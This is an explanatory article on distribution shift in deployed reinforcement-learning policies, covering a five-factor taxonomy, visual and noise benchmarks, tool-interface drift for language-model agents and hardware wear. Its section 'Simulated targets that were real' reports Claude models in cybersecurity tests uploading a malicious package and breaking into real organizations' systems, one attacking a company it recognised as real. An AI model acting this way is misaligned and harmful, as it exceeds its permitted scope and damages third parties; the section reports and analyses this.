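# Distribution shift after deployment in reinforcement learning: changed environments, worn hardware and unfamiliar states

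## What a trained policy takes for granted once it is running

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program, the agent, to make a series of decisions. The agent acts, its surroundings respond, and it receives a numerical reward based on the result. Over many trials, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. The result of training is a policy, a rule that turns observations into actions. Researchers have used such policies to play board games, steer stratospheric balloons and control the plasma in fusion experiments.

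Most policies stop learning after deployment, but the conditions they operate in keep changing. Floors get new carpet, motors weaken, cameras slip out of alignment, and owners change what they want. These are examples of distribution shift, which is a change in the process that generates an agent's states, observations, executed actions, next states or rewards.

### The loop and the frozen policy

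*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates several kinds of accident with a fictional office-cleaning robot. The state of the office at any moment includes the robot's position, the furniture, the messes and the battery charge. The robot cannot observe all of this directly. It receives a partial, slightly noisy observation, perhaps a camera image and some wheel readings. The policy turns this observation into an action, such as a speed for each wheel. The office then enters a new state, and the robot receives a reward, say one point for each mess removed and minus ten for a broken vase.

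The transition dynamics are the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) represents the environment by these dynamics and adds a reward function of state and action.

What training tries to raise is the return, the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview, writes it as

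G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 today, and after 17 steps 0.84, so a quick cleaner scores slightly better than a slow one. Strictly, training raises the *expected* return, an average over everything that might happen. How likely each course of events is depends on a product of terms: the probability of the starting state and then, for every step, the probability that the policy picks this action, that the world moves to that state, and that this reward follows. The designer controls only the policy's term. The rest belongs to the office and to the robot's own body, and training fits the policy to the values those terms had at the time. A policy that is excellent under one set of values may be poor under another.

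Murphy also separates the things that vary while an agent runs. The world's state and the agent's internal memory vary, and the policy's parameters (its weights) may vary too, usually more slowly, as a learning algorithm updates them. Freezing a policy means switching that algorithm off at launch, so the weights stay as they were at the end of training. A frozen policy still reacts to what the camera shows, and one with memory can also react to what happened earlier in the run.

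Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, use "train-then-fix" for the usual practice of training a policy, freezing it, and retraining it once performance has slipped. Their examples run from TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the 1990s, through AlphaGo to the balloon and fusion controllers. They attribute the success of these frozen systems to environments that were stationary or easy to simulate accurately, or to deployments too short or too local for much to drift. They accept that a frozen policy is enough for some problems, such as checkers, where a program that has provably solved the game will not win more often by continuing to learn. A frozen policy is less likely to be enough for an office-cleaning robot with a working life of several years.

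### Why a policy's inputs depend on its outputs

Distribution shift also affects classifiers. A program that labels photographs will make more mistakes if the photographs get darker. Unlike a policy's actions, though, the label it gives one photograph has no influence on which photograph comes next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) pointed out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that in imitation learning, where a policy learns by copying an expert's recorded actions, the learner's actions affect its future inputs. This violates the standard statistical assumption that examples are independent draws from one distribution. Their argument depends only on the loop of observation and action, so it also applies to policies trained by reward.

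A policy's visitation distribution describes how often the policy reaches each state. It is the average, over all steps, of the distribution of states at step *t* when the policy has been in control since the start. Total expected cost is the number of steps multiplied by the expected cost per step under the visitation distribution. Performance therefore depends both on how well the policy acts in each state and on which states it reaches.

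One changed component can move the whole visitation distribution, and the route is easy to trace. For a policy without memory, the chance of being in state s′ at the next step is the sum, over all current states, observations and actions, of

(chance of state s now) × p(o | s) × π(a | o) × p(s′ | s, a)

where π is the policy. The result becomes the first term of the same calculation one step later. Suppose the robot's left wheel now delivers 90% of the speed the policy requests. After one step the robot is a few millimetres out of place. The next image is one that a healthy robot would have met less often, the action that follows from it leads somewhere slightly unusual again, and after a minute the robot may be working along a wall it rarely approached in training. The policy's own mistakes can enter the same calculation and compound, with no change in the world at all.

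Reward is the exception because it does not appear in that product. If the office manager decides that quiet matters more than dust, a frozen policy that does not receive the reward as an input will visit the same states as before but score worse. The new reward can change its behaviour only through further learning.

In *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024) write that shift may reduce an agent's expected return, much as it may reduce a classifier's accuracy. They recommend tracking that return over time rather than averaging it. In their example, three hypothetical agents face steadily worsening shift, and all have an average return of 10. The average hides the fact that one agent's return stays level while another's starts as the highest of the three and ends as the lowest.

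### Five places where a shift can start

Researchers have used "distribution shift" for several different things, and Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, set out to tidy the usage. They begin with everything that one step of interaction produces, namely a state, an observation, an action, a next state and a reward, and split the joint probability into factors:

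p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

The split follows from the chain rule of probability and two simplifying assumptions. The first is that the observation adds no information about the next state once the state and action are known. The second is that it adds none about the reward once the next state is also known. A separate mechanism generates each factor, and a shift occurs when at least one of these mechanisms changes in situations that actually arise.

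The first factor, p(s), counts as a source of shift only at the start of an episode, because every later state is the "next state" of the step before it. It shifts if someone moves the charging dock to another room or rearranges the desks overnight. Wibowo and colleagues also include the fixed appearance of a scene, such as the colour of the walls, in this factor.

When the observation mechanism, p(o | s), shifts, the camera produces a different picture of the same office. Dirt on the lens or a bent camera mount would cause this shift.

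The middle factor, p(a | s, o), is the least intuitive. Wibowo and colleagues call it the policy implementation: the same weights and the same input yield different actions, for instance because engineers have moved the policy to a chip that rounds numbers more coarsely. Tai (2026), in *Same Weights, Different Robot*, gives a striking case from vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions. Such a network typically emits numbers on a normalized scale, and a separate file of statistics converts them into physical movements:

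movement = q₀₁ + z(q₉₉ − q₀₁)

Here z is the network's output for one direction of motion, and q₀₁ and q₉₉ are a low and a high quantile of the movements in a training dataset. Tai replaced the file containing these quantiles with one from a sibling dataset and replayed recorded demonstrations in a simulator. Successes fell from 28 out of 28 to 2 out of 28. No network was running, so the test does not show whether a live policy could have used new observations to correct itself. The test comes from imitation learning, but any policy whose outputs are converted in this way has the same weak point, regardless of how it was trained.

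The fourth factor, p(s′ | s, a), is the transition dynamics. It shifts when the same action in the same state has a different result, for example because carpet now covers the tiles or a wheel has worn down. The last factor, p(r | s, a, s′), is the reward mechanism, which shifts when the same event earns a different reward.

The boundary between policy and environment is partly a matter of convention. Wibowo and colleagues define the action as the policy's output, so they count noise added afterwards as a change in dynamics, and rounding inside the computation that selects the action as part of the implementation. Tai places the boundary further out, at the command that reaches the robot's controller. The choice doesn't change the physics, but anyone comparing two claims of robustness needs to know where the boundary lies in each.

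Movement in the environment is not by itself a shift. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of obstacles that advance one cell per step under a fixed rule. The states change but the rule does not, so no shift has occurred. A shift would occur if the obstacles began to move at random or two cells at a time. Similarly, people walking around an office are not a shift for a robot that trained among people who walked around in the same way.

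### Sources, timing and symptoms

The taxonomy separates what changes, when it changes and what effects an observer sees. The five factors describe what changes. The literature usually treats a change between training and launch as out-of-distribution generalization, whereas a change while the agent is running is non-stationarity. Both can happen to the same robot. The observable effects include a different visitation distribution, different trajectories, a lower return or more failures.

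Much of the confusion in the literature comes from using the name of a source for an effect. In offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from a fixed set of recordings, "distributional shift" often means the mismatch between the states in the recordings and the states the new policy visits. That mismatch can arise even if nothing in the world has changed, because the policy is new. Some real shifts also leave the observations looking the same. Wibowo and colleagues regard working back from symptoms to an unknown source as an open problem.

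Noise in a policy's observations and noise in its actions can have very different effects. Wibowo and colleagues reproduce results from an earlier benchmark, Robust-Gymnasium, for a policy trained with the common algorithm PPO to run a simulated two-legged body. Its return was 5,751 without disturbance. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 reduced the return to 901 when added to observations and to 3,790 when added to actions. These results are good evidence against quoting a single figure for "robustness to noise", but only weak evidence that sensing matters more than actuation, because noise with the same standard deviation may not be equally severe for observations and actions.

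In their own experiment, on a 30-by-30 grid, the ranking of the algorithms even reversed after the change, which came after episode 250. The agents kept learning throughout. Before the change, agents using DQN, another standard algorithm, succeeded about 96% of the time and PPO agents about 73%.

| Change after episode 250 | DQN, mean success afterwards | PPO, mean success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
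| Obstacles start to move (dynamics) | 80% | 46% |
| The agent's view slips by one cell along each axis (observation) | 44% | 76% |

The exact figures deserve little weight because there were five runs per condition and results varied widely between runs. Still, a test limited to the first row would have picked a different winner than a test limited to the second.

### Environment, hardware and unfamiliar states

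Engineers usually say that the environment changed, the hardware wore out, or the robot got into a situation it had never seen, rather than talking about factors. The first two descriptions translate fairly directly into factors.

| Everyday description | Factor that may have shifted | Cleaning-robot example |
|---|---|---|
| Changed environment | Starting state | Desks in new positions each morning |
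| | Transition dynamics | Carpet over tiles |
| | Reward | Quiet now matters more than dust |
| Altered hardware | Observation | Dirty or crooked camera |
| | Transition dynamics | Worn wheel, weaker motor |
| | Policy implementation | New chip with coarser rounding |

Transition dynamics appears twice because the robot's body and its surroundings both determine what an action does. A policy can find it hard to distinguish a slippery floor from a slipping wheel. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) stress in *RoboAda* that a camera reveals little of this, since a worn joint looks like a healthy one and a full mug looks like an empty one. A frozen policy then sends the commands that would have suited the original robot, and the arm falls short. They worked in simulation with models that learned mainly from demonstrations, but this failure requires only that the weights stay fixed. A single repair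 can also change several factors at once, as when fitting a different arm changes how the robot moves and, if the arm is in view, how the scene looks.

The table has no row for unfamiliar states because they usually result from something else. The robot may end up along a strange wall because of the carpet, the wheel, or its own earlier mistake. It may also have met a situation that was always possible but that its finite training run happened to miss. Behdin and colleagues instead treat "emergent novelty" as one of four separate causes of change after deployment, alongside the agent's own influence on its surroundings, changes in dynamics (including hardware ageing), and evolving goals. This suits their argument that learning should never stop, since novelty will keep arising whatever its origin. The five-factor view is more useful for anyone who has to repair the robot, because a worn wheel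 and a gap in training need different fixes.

### The safety concern and three responses

Distribution shift entered AI safety largely through *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, in which Amodei and colleagues listed robustness to it among five practical research problems about accidents. In their examples, a cleaning robot uses harsh factory-floor chemicals in an office, or meets an office pet for the first time and tries to wash it with soap. They also warned that a learned system may be confident while it is wrong, and so fail without warning. For example, an agent might overload a power grid because it has mistakenly concluded that a region is short of electricity. They wanted systems that often perform well in new conditions and recognize when they are performing badly. A later survey, *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025), extended this work by pairing specific causes of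 shift with specific safety problems.

One of engineers' three broad responses is robustness training before launch. They train the policy under many varied or deliberately bad conditions, hoping that one set of weights will work in whatever conditions it meets later. Amodei and colleagues reported that training on several distributions had helped in speech recognition. Robustness training may not prepare the policy for a change that nobody thought to include.

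Online adaptation changes the agent's behaviour during deployment in response to recent experience. Behdin and colleagues make the strongest case for it where a reward signal is still available after launch. For example, programmers accept or reject suggestions from Cursor Tab, a code-completion system, and its makers use that feedback to update the policy in cycles of one and a half to two hours. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) kept updating one shared policy from the experience of 16 two-armed robots and reached an average success rate of 95% over eight tasks. Adaptation can also leave the policy's weights unchanged, as when Zhang and colleagues correct the commands a frozen policy sends. The objection to online adaptation is that an algorithm able to update itself is hard to trust. Lyft's engineers raised this about their system for matching drivers to riders,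 which learns while in service, and they ran extensive experiments before the global rollout.

Post-deployment monitoring tests whether something has changed or performance has declined, without changing the policy. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), for example, compares eight detectors. In one of its test environments, a trained policy lands a simulated spacecraft while the experimenters inject faults. The software records the commanded and executed actions separately, which a monitor on a real robot may not be able to do. A monitor may also lack access to the reward. A cleaning robot's monitor, for example, has no score to track unless somebody counts the messes. Because detecting a problem doesn't fix it, Amodei and colleagues suggested asking a human or falling back on a more conservative policy, but conceded that there may be no time to ask in urgent situations.

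## Changes in the environment

A deployed policy's environment can change in four main ways. The scene may look different or have a new layout, the same action may have different physical effects, the goal may change, and other agents may behave differently towards the policy.

These changes reach the return by two routes. Let x stand for a single transition: a state, the action the policy takes there and the state that follows. Write d(x) for the share of steps on which that transition occurs, and r(x) for its average reward. Without discounting, the average reward per step is the sum of d(x) · r(x) over all transitions, so a change in the environment alters it by exactly

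Σ [d_new(x) − d_old(x)] · r_old(x) + Σ d_new(x) · [r_new(x) − r_old(x)]

The left-hand sum is the effect of different things happening. The right-hand sum is the effect of the same things earning different rewards.

Suppose the cleaning robot earns one point for each mess it removes and loses ten for each vase it breaks. In 1,000 steps, it removes 50 messes and breaks one vase, so it earns 40 points. New carpet then slows it down, so it removes only 30 messes, still breaks one vase, and earns 20 points. If instead the tiles stay and the office manager starts deducting 0.02 points per step for noise, the robot also earns 20 points, but someone who watched only its movements would miss the new rule.

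A changed scene (the starting-state factor) and changed physics (the transition dynamics) act through the left-hand sum, and a changed goal (the reward mechanism) acts through the right-hand sum. Other agents can affect both sums. When the scene changes, the policy may misidentify what is in it, or identify it correctly but have learned no good response.

### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

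Some changes happen at a clear point in time, as when movers rearrange an office overnight or when the obstacles began to move partway through the grid experiment described earlier. Others are gradual, such as a carpet wearing thin over several years. Each week is much like the last, so an engineer who compares the robot's performance with its own recent record may never notice the decline.

Daylight and seasons change in cycles, and whether these changes count as a distribution shift depends on the conditions the policy trained on. If a robot trained through a whole year, winter is within its training distribution. A robot that trained only in July meets a shift every winter, but its makers can predict that shift, and a trial lasting one full cycle will expose most of the problem.

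Outdoor machines face all three patterns at once. Vibhor Sood, co-founder of the farm-robot company Burro, describes these conditions in The Robot Report's *Building robots for unpredictable, infrastructure-free environments* (2026). Light, mud and foliage change how the same row of plants looks, temperatures range from below freezing to 120°F (49°C), and a construction site changes physically every day. Sood argues that only field experience can prepare a robot for this, but he has a commercial interest in the claim because Burro sells that experience. The article is a company's account and does not mention reinforcement learning, so it is evidence of how much surroundings vary, but not of how well a trained policy performs in them.

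### Weather and road layouts

RL-ViGen, a benchmark that Yuan and colleagues published in 2023, measures what changed scenes do to policies that act on camera images. Its designers train each policy in one visual setting and then run it, with no further learning, in settings it has never met. Wibowo and colleagues recomputed the results as losses relative to training:

loss = (training reference − score in the new setting) / training reference

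They read the training references off the published learning curves with a digitizing tool, averaging the last 10% of training, so the percentages are approximate.

In CARLA, a driving simulator, the policies trained on highways. The tests changed the weather and lighting at three levels of difficulty, or moved the car to roads with roundabouts, narrow lanes and tunnels. These are the returns of five of the seven methods, with the change from the training reference in brackets:

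| Method | End of training | Easy weather | Medium weather | Hard weather | New road layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEA | 90 | 98 (+8%) | 65 (−28%) | 22 (−76%) | 3.3 (−96%) |
| SRM | 92 | 90 (−3%) | 63 (−32%) | 45 (−51%) | 13 (−86%) |
| PIE-G | 90 | 57 (−37%) | 58 (−36%) | 22 (−76%) | 12 (−87%) |
| DrQ-v2 | 90 | 38 (−58%) | 8.7 (−90%) | 3.2 (−96%) | −0.1 (−100%) |
| DrQ | 38 | 32 (−17%) | 22 (−43%) | 23 (−40%) | 16 (−58%) |

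SVEA's 8% gain in easy weather could come from error in reading the curves or from ordinary variation between runs, but its 96% loss on new roads is too large for either to explain. Four of these methods finished training within three points of one another but scored between 3 and 45 in hard weather, a spread that could hardly have been predicted from their training returns.

The ranking also depends on the type of change. SVEA has the highest return in easy weather, SRM in hard weather and DrQ on new roads. DrQ's result is somewhat doubtful, because it had the lowest return of all seven methods at the end of training and so had less return to lose. It also beat SRM on the new roads by only 16 to 13.

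Wibowo and colleagues assign both the weather and the road layout to the starting-state factor, since the simulator fixes both when an episode begins. The factor a change belongs to is therefore a poor guide to how much damage to expect. Mild rain does less damage than a roundabout, probably because it changes the picture but leaves the right steering much the same, whereas a roundabout calls for steering that no highway ever required. SVEA trains partly on artificially altered images, which can teach a policy to ignore a change of appearance but not to drive round a roundabout.

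The reversal was even sharper on Adroit, a set of simulated robot-hand tasks. Under the hard colour change, PIE-G succeeded in 60% of attempts and SGQN, another of the methods, in 32%. Under the hard camera-view change, PIE-G succeeded in 16% and SGQN in 51%. VRL3 had the highest success rate of the six methods in training, at 90%. Its rate fell to zero under even the easy colour change, but was still 61% when the camera moved slightly.

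Harder conditions did not hurt every method equally either. On standing and walking tasks with a simulated four-legged Unitree robot, SGQN lost 47% under the easy visual changes and 79% under the hard ones, while PIE-G lost 64% and 69%. The "easy" and "hard" settings are specific to each simulator, so a 50% loss in CARLA and a 50% loss with the robot hand do not indicate equal fragility. Comparisons within a simulator are more reliable, and no single method held up best under every condition in any of the simulators.

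### Other agents that adapt

People, competitors and other programs respond to a policy once it is running. From the point of view of a single agent, their behaviour is part of the transition dynamics:

p(s′ | s, a) = Σ μ(b | s) · p(s′ | s, a, b)

Here b is what the other agents do, μ is their policy, and the sum runs over all their possible actions. If μ changes, the left-hand side changes too, even though the physics on the right stays the same.

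Suppose people step aside nine times out of ten when the cleaning robot drives down a corridor. After a month they have learned that it always brakes, and they step aside only half the time. The robot's chance of getting through without stopping has fallen from 90% to 50%, although its floor, wheels and weights have not changed. As Wibowo and colleagues point out, whether this counts as a change in the dynamics depends on how one defines the system. A model that includes everyone's actions would attribute the change to the other people's policies and treat the dynamics as unchanged.

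A deployed policy helps to cause some of the changes in its environment. Office workers cut in front of a robot because it brakes for them, whereas movers would rearrange the desks whatever the robot did. Recordings of the workers from before the launch don't include this behaviour, and the workers will respond differently to a replacement policy that makes the robot move differently.

Sood describes a friendlier form of adaptation, in which customers organize their workflow around a working robot within weeks of adopting it. They then treat its failure as they would the failure of critical infrastructure. The same breakdown now does them more harm, so their adaptation has changed the reward as well.

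Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning have long studied this problem as a source of non-stationarity. Wibowo and colleagues list methods that model partners, form beliefs about them, or limit the size of each learning update. These methods require either continued learning or a policy designed to infer what its partners are doing. A frozen policy that cannot make such inferences has only the responses it learned for its training partners.

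### Four years in a chemical plant

A reinforcement-learning policy has controlled a distillation column at ENEOS Materials' Yokkaichi plant in Japan for more than four years. The column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes how the policy took over that job. Yokogawa, which developed the system with ENEOS, sponsored the article.

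The column's conditions kept changing after launch. The outside temperature swung by about 40°C over the year, the feedstock's composition varied from day to day, and the plant shut down regularly for maintenance. All of these can shift the transition dynamics, because a given valve setting has a different effect when the feed or the available heat is different.

Before giving the policy direct control, the engineers built a simulator from plant data, trained the policy there, and trained it further whenever they found its behaviour hard to explain. For the next six months it only recommended settings, and operators reviewed these and typed the ones they accepted into the control system by hand. Once the policy had direct control, it worked within rule-based limits, the plant's existing alarms and automatic safety cut-offs stayed active, and operators could switch it off.

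The policy ran for 840 hours in its first test, from January 17 to February 21, 2022, with no manual takeover and no substandard product. Over the following year, it used about 40% less steam than manual control. Yokogawa (2023) stated that the same control model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown, and ENEOS reports no problems with the model since.

This is good evidence that a policy can run safely for years in a changing plant, but weaker evidence about how much shift the policy itself can handle. The 40% saving is relative to human operators, not to the policy's own performance before a change. Neither account specifies how extensive the modifications were or which temperatures the simulator covered, so training may already have included cold winter conditions. ENEOS also chose this column because it had a clear objective and useful data, which a robot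 on a building site rarely has.

### Agents whose tools change

A language-model agent acts by writing text, some of which other software executes as tool calls. A shop's agent might call a tool that modifies an order. Developers often train such agents partly by reinforcement learning, with a reward for completed tasks, and they often rename, merge or reorganize the tools later. Renaming a tool changes the description the agent reads and causes calls that use the old name to return an error.

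In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the interface. Their software rewrites a set of tools into an equivalent form and translates every call back into the original action. The tasks, possible actions and reachable states stay the same, so any difference in success comes from the interface. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with the reinforcement-learning algorithm GRPO and tested it on 2,748 tasks through 12 interfaces. The table gives success rates for four of them.

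| Interface in the test | Before RL | After RL on the original interface | After RL on a mixture of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | 82% | 81% |
| All tools in a domain merged into one | 36% | 47% | 79% |
| One action spread over several calls (open, write, commit) | 28% | 30% | 62% |
| Agent must first look up the arguments | 7% | 13% | 75% |

An agent that succeeded 82% of the time on the interface it was trained on would succeed only 13% of the time if its developers added a compulsory look-up step. The same change lowered the untrained model's success rate from 77% to 7%, so reinforcement learning did not create this weakness, but training on one interface removed little of it. Renaming tools with a prefix, reordering their arguments or deleting their descriptions lowered the trained agent's success rate by at most a few percentage points.

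With the merged tools, several models often chose the right action but called it by a tool name that no longer existed. Liu and colleagues confirmed this by executing the rejected calls as the actions they stood for, which raised success most on that interface. Newer models did better, but two closed models, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, still varied by 32 points across equivalent interfaces.

Training on the mixture seems to help mainly with the kinds of interface in the mixture. When Liu and colleagues rewrote the tools of four existing benchmarks, the mixture-trained agent gained an average of 3 percentage points on the kinds of interface seen in training and 0.3 points on the others.

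*Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) tests changes closer to routine software maintenance: outdated examples left in tool descriptions, renamed parameters, and added distractor tools with overlapping descriptions. With these changes, the same fixed model, Qwen3.5-9B, failed on 22 of the tasks it had previously solved in a 300-task benchmark, and on 45 in a 200-task benchmark with heavier changes. A breakdown on the 300-task benchmark showed that the distractor tools caused most of the drop in performance. The experiment does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, but any agent whose weights stay fixed faces the same problem.

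Of those 67 failures, 65 were invalid or incomplete calls, which ordinary software can detect. Agents that operate a computer through its screen can also fail in detectable ways. In *Harness Tax for GUI Agents* (2026), a change of interface raised the number of episodes that ended in repeated format errors from 2 to 20, though the researchers ran each configuration only once. Other failures produce no error. When Liu and colleagues made agents look up arguments first, the agents usually made a valid call with the wrong values.

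### Simulated targets that were real

In four incidents during 2026, Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The tools worked, but a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open, although the test designers had written in the prompts that Claude had no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of the incidents in July. In September Anthropic disclosed the fourth and published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

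In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and fifteen systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked by one of those systems to enter a security vendor's database. It wrote in its reasoning throughout the incident that it was in a simulation.

Parts of this fit the definition of distribution shift well. An upload that would have harmed nobody in a sealed test now reached strangers' computers, which is a change in transition dynamics. The observation mechanism had changed too, because the prompt described a connected machine as an isolated one. Wibowo and colleagues give a simpler example of how such a change can go unnoticed. An agent starts on the left 70% of the time and its camera is accurate. Later it starts on the left only 30% of the time and its camera is mirrored. It sees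 "left" on 70% of starts either way, so it can discover the difference only by moving. Likewise, a prompt that rules out internet access reads the same whether or not it is true, and the models had to act before they could find out. Anthropic had also never tested models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within its permitted scope.

However, distribution shift does not fully explain the attacks, because the models learned a good deal about their environment. Anthropic first attributed the attacks largely to a mistaken belief that the targets were simulated, but withdrew that explanation after replaying the Mythos 5 run with edited evidence. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed what it did. Only unambiguous proof made it stop. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that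 saw the same tool outputs without the preceding context were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. Claude Opus 4.7 had correctly identified its target as a real company and attacked it anyway because it assumed that anything it could reach was part of the exercise.

Anthropic concluded that the models showed biased reasoning and recklessness, but it found no single root cause in training. Biased reasoning also appeared in transcripts from reinforcement learning, so it was not limited to the misconfigured tests, though it did not become more frequent as training went on. In a later simulated replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The behaviour caused real damage because the environment had changed. Proper isolation from the internet would have prevented that damage, but the models would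 still have behaved the same way.

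## Worn and altered hardware

A robot's policy depends on the robot's sensors, processor and motors. Any of these can change while the policy's weights stay the same, and most of the changes are far less severe than a breakdown.

### One controller, several faults

A simple controller shows how hardware faults differ. Suppose a robot arm starts 100 mm from its target and has five steps to get within 5 mm. At each step, the controller measures the remaining distance and commands the arm to cover half of it. With undamaged hardware, the distance falls to 50, 25, 12.5, 6.25 and 3.1 mm, so the arm succeeds.

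If the motor weakens and delivers only 80% of each requested movement, the arm covers 40% of the remaining distance per step instead of 50%. After five steps it still has 0.6⁵ = 7.8% of the distance to go, or 7.8 mm, so the task now fails even though no part has broken.

Other faults in the same arm have different effects:

| Fault | Distance from target after five steps | Distance in the long run |
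|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 mm | 0 mm |
| Motor delivers 80% of each movement | 7.8 mm | 0 mm |
| Each command takes effect one step late | 25 mm, on the far side | 0 mm |
| One reading drops out and the software substitutes zero | 6.25 mm | 0 mm |
| Sensor reads 6 mm too low | 8.9 mm | 6 mm |

The weak motor mainly makes the arm slower to reach the target. The controller measures the shortfall and keeps correcting it, and a sixth step would bring the arm to within 4.7 mm. The biased sensor makes the arm stop 6 mm short of the target, where the reading is zero. Extra time doesn't reduce this error, and the controller has no second measurement that could reveal it.

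A delay makes the arm overshoot because the controller keeps commanding movement over a distance the arm has already covered. The effect of a dropout depends on how the software handles the missing reading. Substituting zero wastes a step. Repeating the last good reading can be much worse. For example, a sensor frozen at 100 mm would make the controller command 50 mm of movement at every step, and after five steps the arm would be 150 mm past its target.

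Backlash is play between gear teeth. When a motor reverses, the teeth must cross the gap before the joint moves. Backlash matters more for tasks that need small corrections back and forth, such as threading a needle, because the arm loses this distance at every reversal. An arm carrying a box steadily in one direction loses it at most once.

A camera that has moved acts like a biased sensor. If its mount tilts by one degree, an object a metre away appears to shift by about 17 mm. Wibowo and colleagues calculated that the six methods in the Adroit robot-hand tests lost between 9% and 32% of their training success rate after a small change in the camera's position, angle and field of view, and between 43% and 81% after a larger one. Replacing the whole arm caused greater losses. In another of the benchmark's simulators, policies trained on one model of arm were tested on two others that accepted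 the same commands. All seven methods lost between 75% and 84% of their return, partly because the new arms moved differently and perhaps partly because they looked different on camera.

A change in the processor's numerical precision can change which action a policy takes. Suppose a policy scores two possible actions at 2.34 and 2.31 and takes the higher. A chip that rounds to one decimal place scores both at 2.3 and may pick the other one. Most such switches probably do little harm, since the policy rated the two actions almost equally, but a different action leads to a different next state, and small differences can build up. There is little evidence on how often this matters. Wibowo and colleagues mapped a selection of studies on robustness and adaptation and found none that tested a change in how the hardware or software executes the policy.

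### Why equal noise is not an equal disturbance

In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how policies cope with unreliable observations or actions. They name sensor noise and time delays as causes of wrong observations, and inaccurate execution and malfunctions as causes of altered actions. The earlier noise results for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged body, come from their benchmark. They trained the policy without noise, then added random noise with an average of zero during testing.

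Noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 reduced the return by 84% when added to observations and by 34% when added to actions. At 0.15, the reductions were 89% and 47%.

The two losses are not directly comparable, because noise of 0.10 disturbs motor commands and observations by different amounts. HalfCheetah's motor commands range from −1 to 1, so 0.10 is 5% of the full range. Its observations mix joint angles in radians with speeds. An error of 0.10 in an angle is almost six degrees, but the same error in the speed of a fast-moving joint hardly matters.

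The noise also takes different routes to the motors. Action noise arrives at the size the experimenters chose. Observation noise passes through the policy first, and the policy can amplify it. For small errors, the resulting error in one motor command is roughly

Σ (∂a/∂oᵢ) · εᵢ

where εᵢ is the noise in reading i and ∂a/∂oᵢ is how strongly the command responds to that reading. HalfCheetah's policy receives 17 readings. If a command responded to each of them with a slope of 1, independent noise of 0.10 in every reading would give the command an error of 0.10 × √17 = 0.41, about four times the noise in the action test. A fairer comparison would take both noise levels from the specifications of real sensors and motors, or adjust them until they disturbed the executed commands equally.

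The frequency of noise matters as well as its size. On a simulated four-legged body, Gu and colleagues found that noise in the observations every 50 steps did more damage than the same noise every 100 steps. A loose connector that fails twice as often should likewise do more harm.

None of these tests models wear well. Zero-mean noise can change direction from step to step, so some of it cancels out, but a weak motor or a bent camera mount causes errors in the same direction every time. A policy could therefore do well in the noise test and still fail with a slightly worn joint.

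### Heat passes, wear stays

Some hardware changes reverse without repair, unlike a worn gear or a camera knocked crooked. *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation* (Sagar and Senanayake, 2026) describes three that occur in ordinary use: motors lose torque as they heat up, current reaches its limit when an arm presses against something, and the supply voltage drops under load, which limits speed. The same command then produces a weaker, later or noisier movement. Rest or a lighter load restores the original behaviour.

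Resting the motors is a simple diagnostic test. If performance recovers once they have cooled, heat was the likely cause. If it doesn't, the engineers should look for wear, a moved sensor or a change in the surroundings.

In *AutoEval*, Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) found that a robot policy's success rate dropped after about eight hours of testing, which they attributed to overheating motors in the arm, which costs less than $3,500. Their station tests policies around the clock, using one learned program to judge whether each attempt succeeded and another to reset the scene. The policy, Open-π₀, tried to open a drawer 450 times over about 11 hours, in nine batches of 50. The first seven batches stayed within the 10% either way that they regard as normal variation. They now rest the arm for 20 minutes every six hours.

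Open-π₀ learned by imitation, as did the other policies they tested, but a hot motor would weaken the movements of any frozen policy.

The same station produced little sign of permanent wear. Zhou and colleagues repeated some of their tests after two months, during which the station had operated for about 200 hours:

| Policy and task | Successes out of 50, first test | Two months later |
|---|---|---|
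| OpenVLA, open drawer | 39 | 40 |
| OpenVLA, close drawer | 48 | 46 |
| OpenVLA, put toy eggplant in basket | 4 | 1 |
| Open-π₀, open drawer | 30 | 29 |
| Open-π₀, close drawer | 45 | 46 |

They credit this stability partly to limits on each joint's effort, which stop a bad policy from pressing too hard against objects, and partly to large pretrained models that tolerate slight changes in the scene.

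This is encouraging, but it does not rule out wear. With 50 attempts per test, a real fall of ten percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed. The station also reran any attempt in which a motor failed and counted only the rerun, so a rising number of motor failures would not have lowered the score. And 200 hours is only five weeks of work at 40 hours a week.

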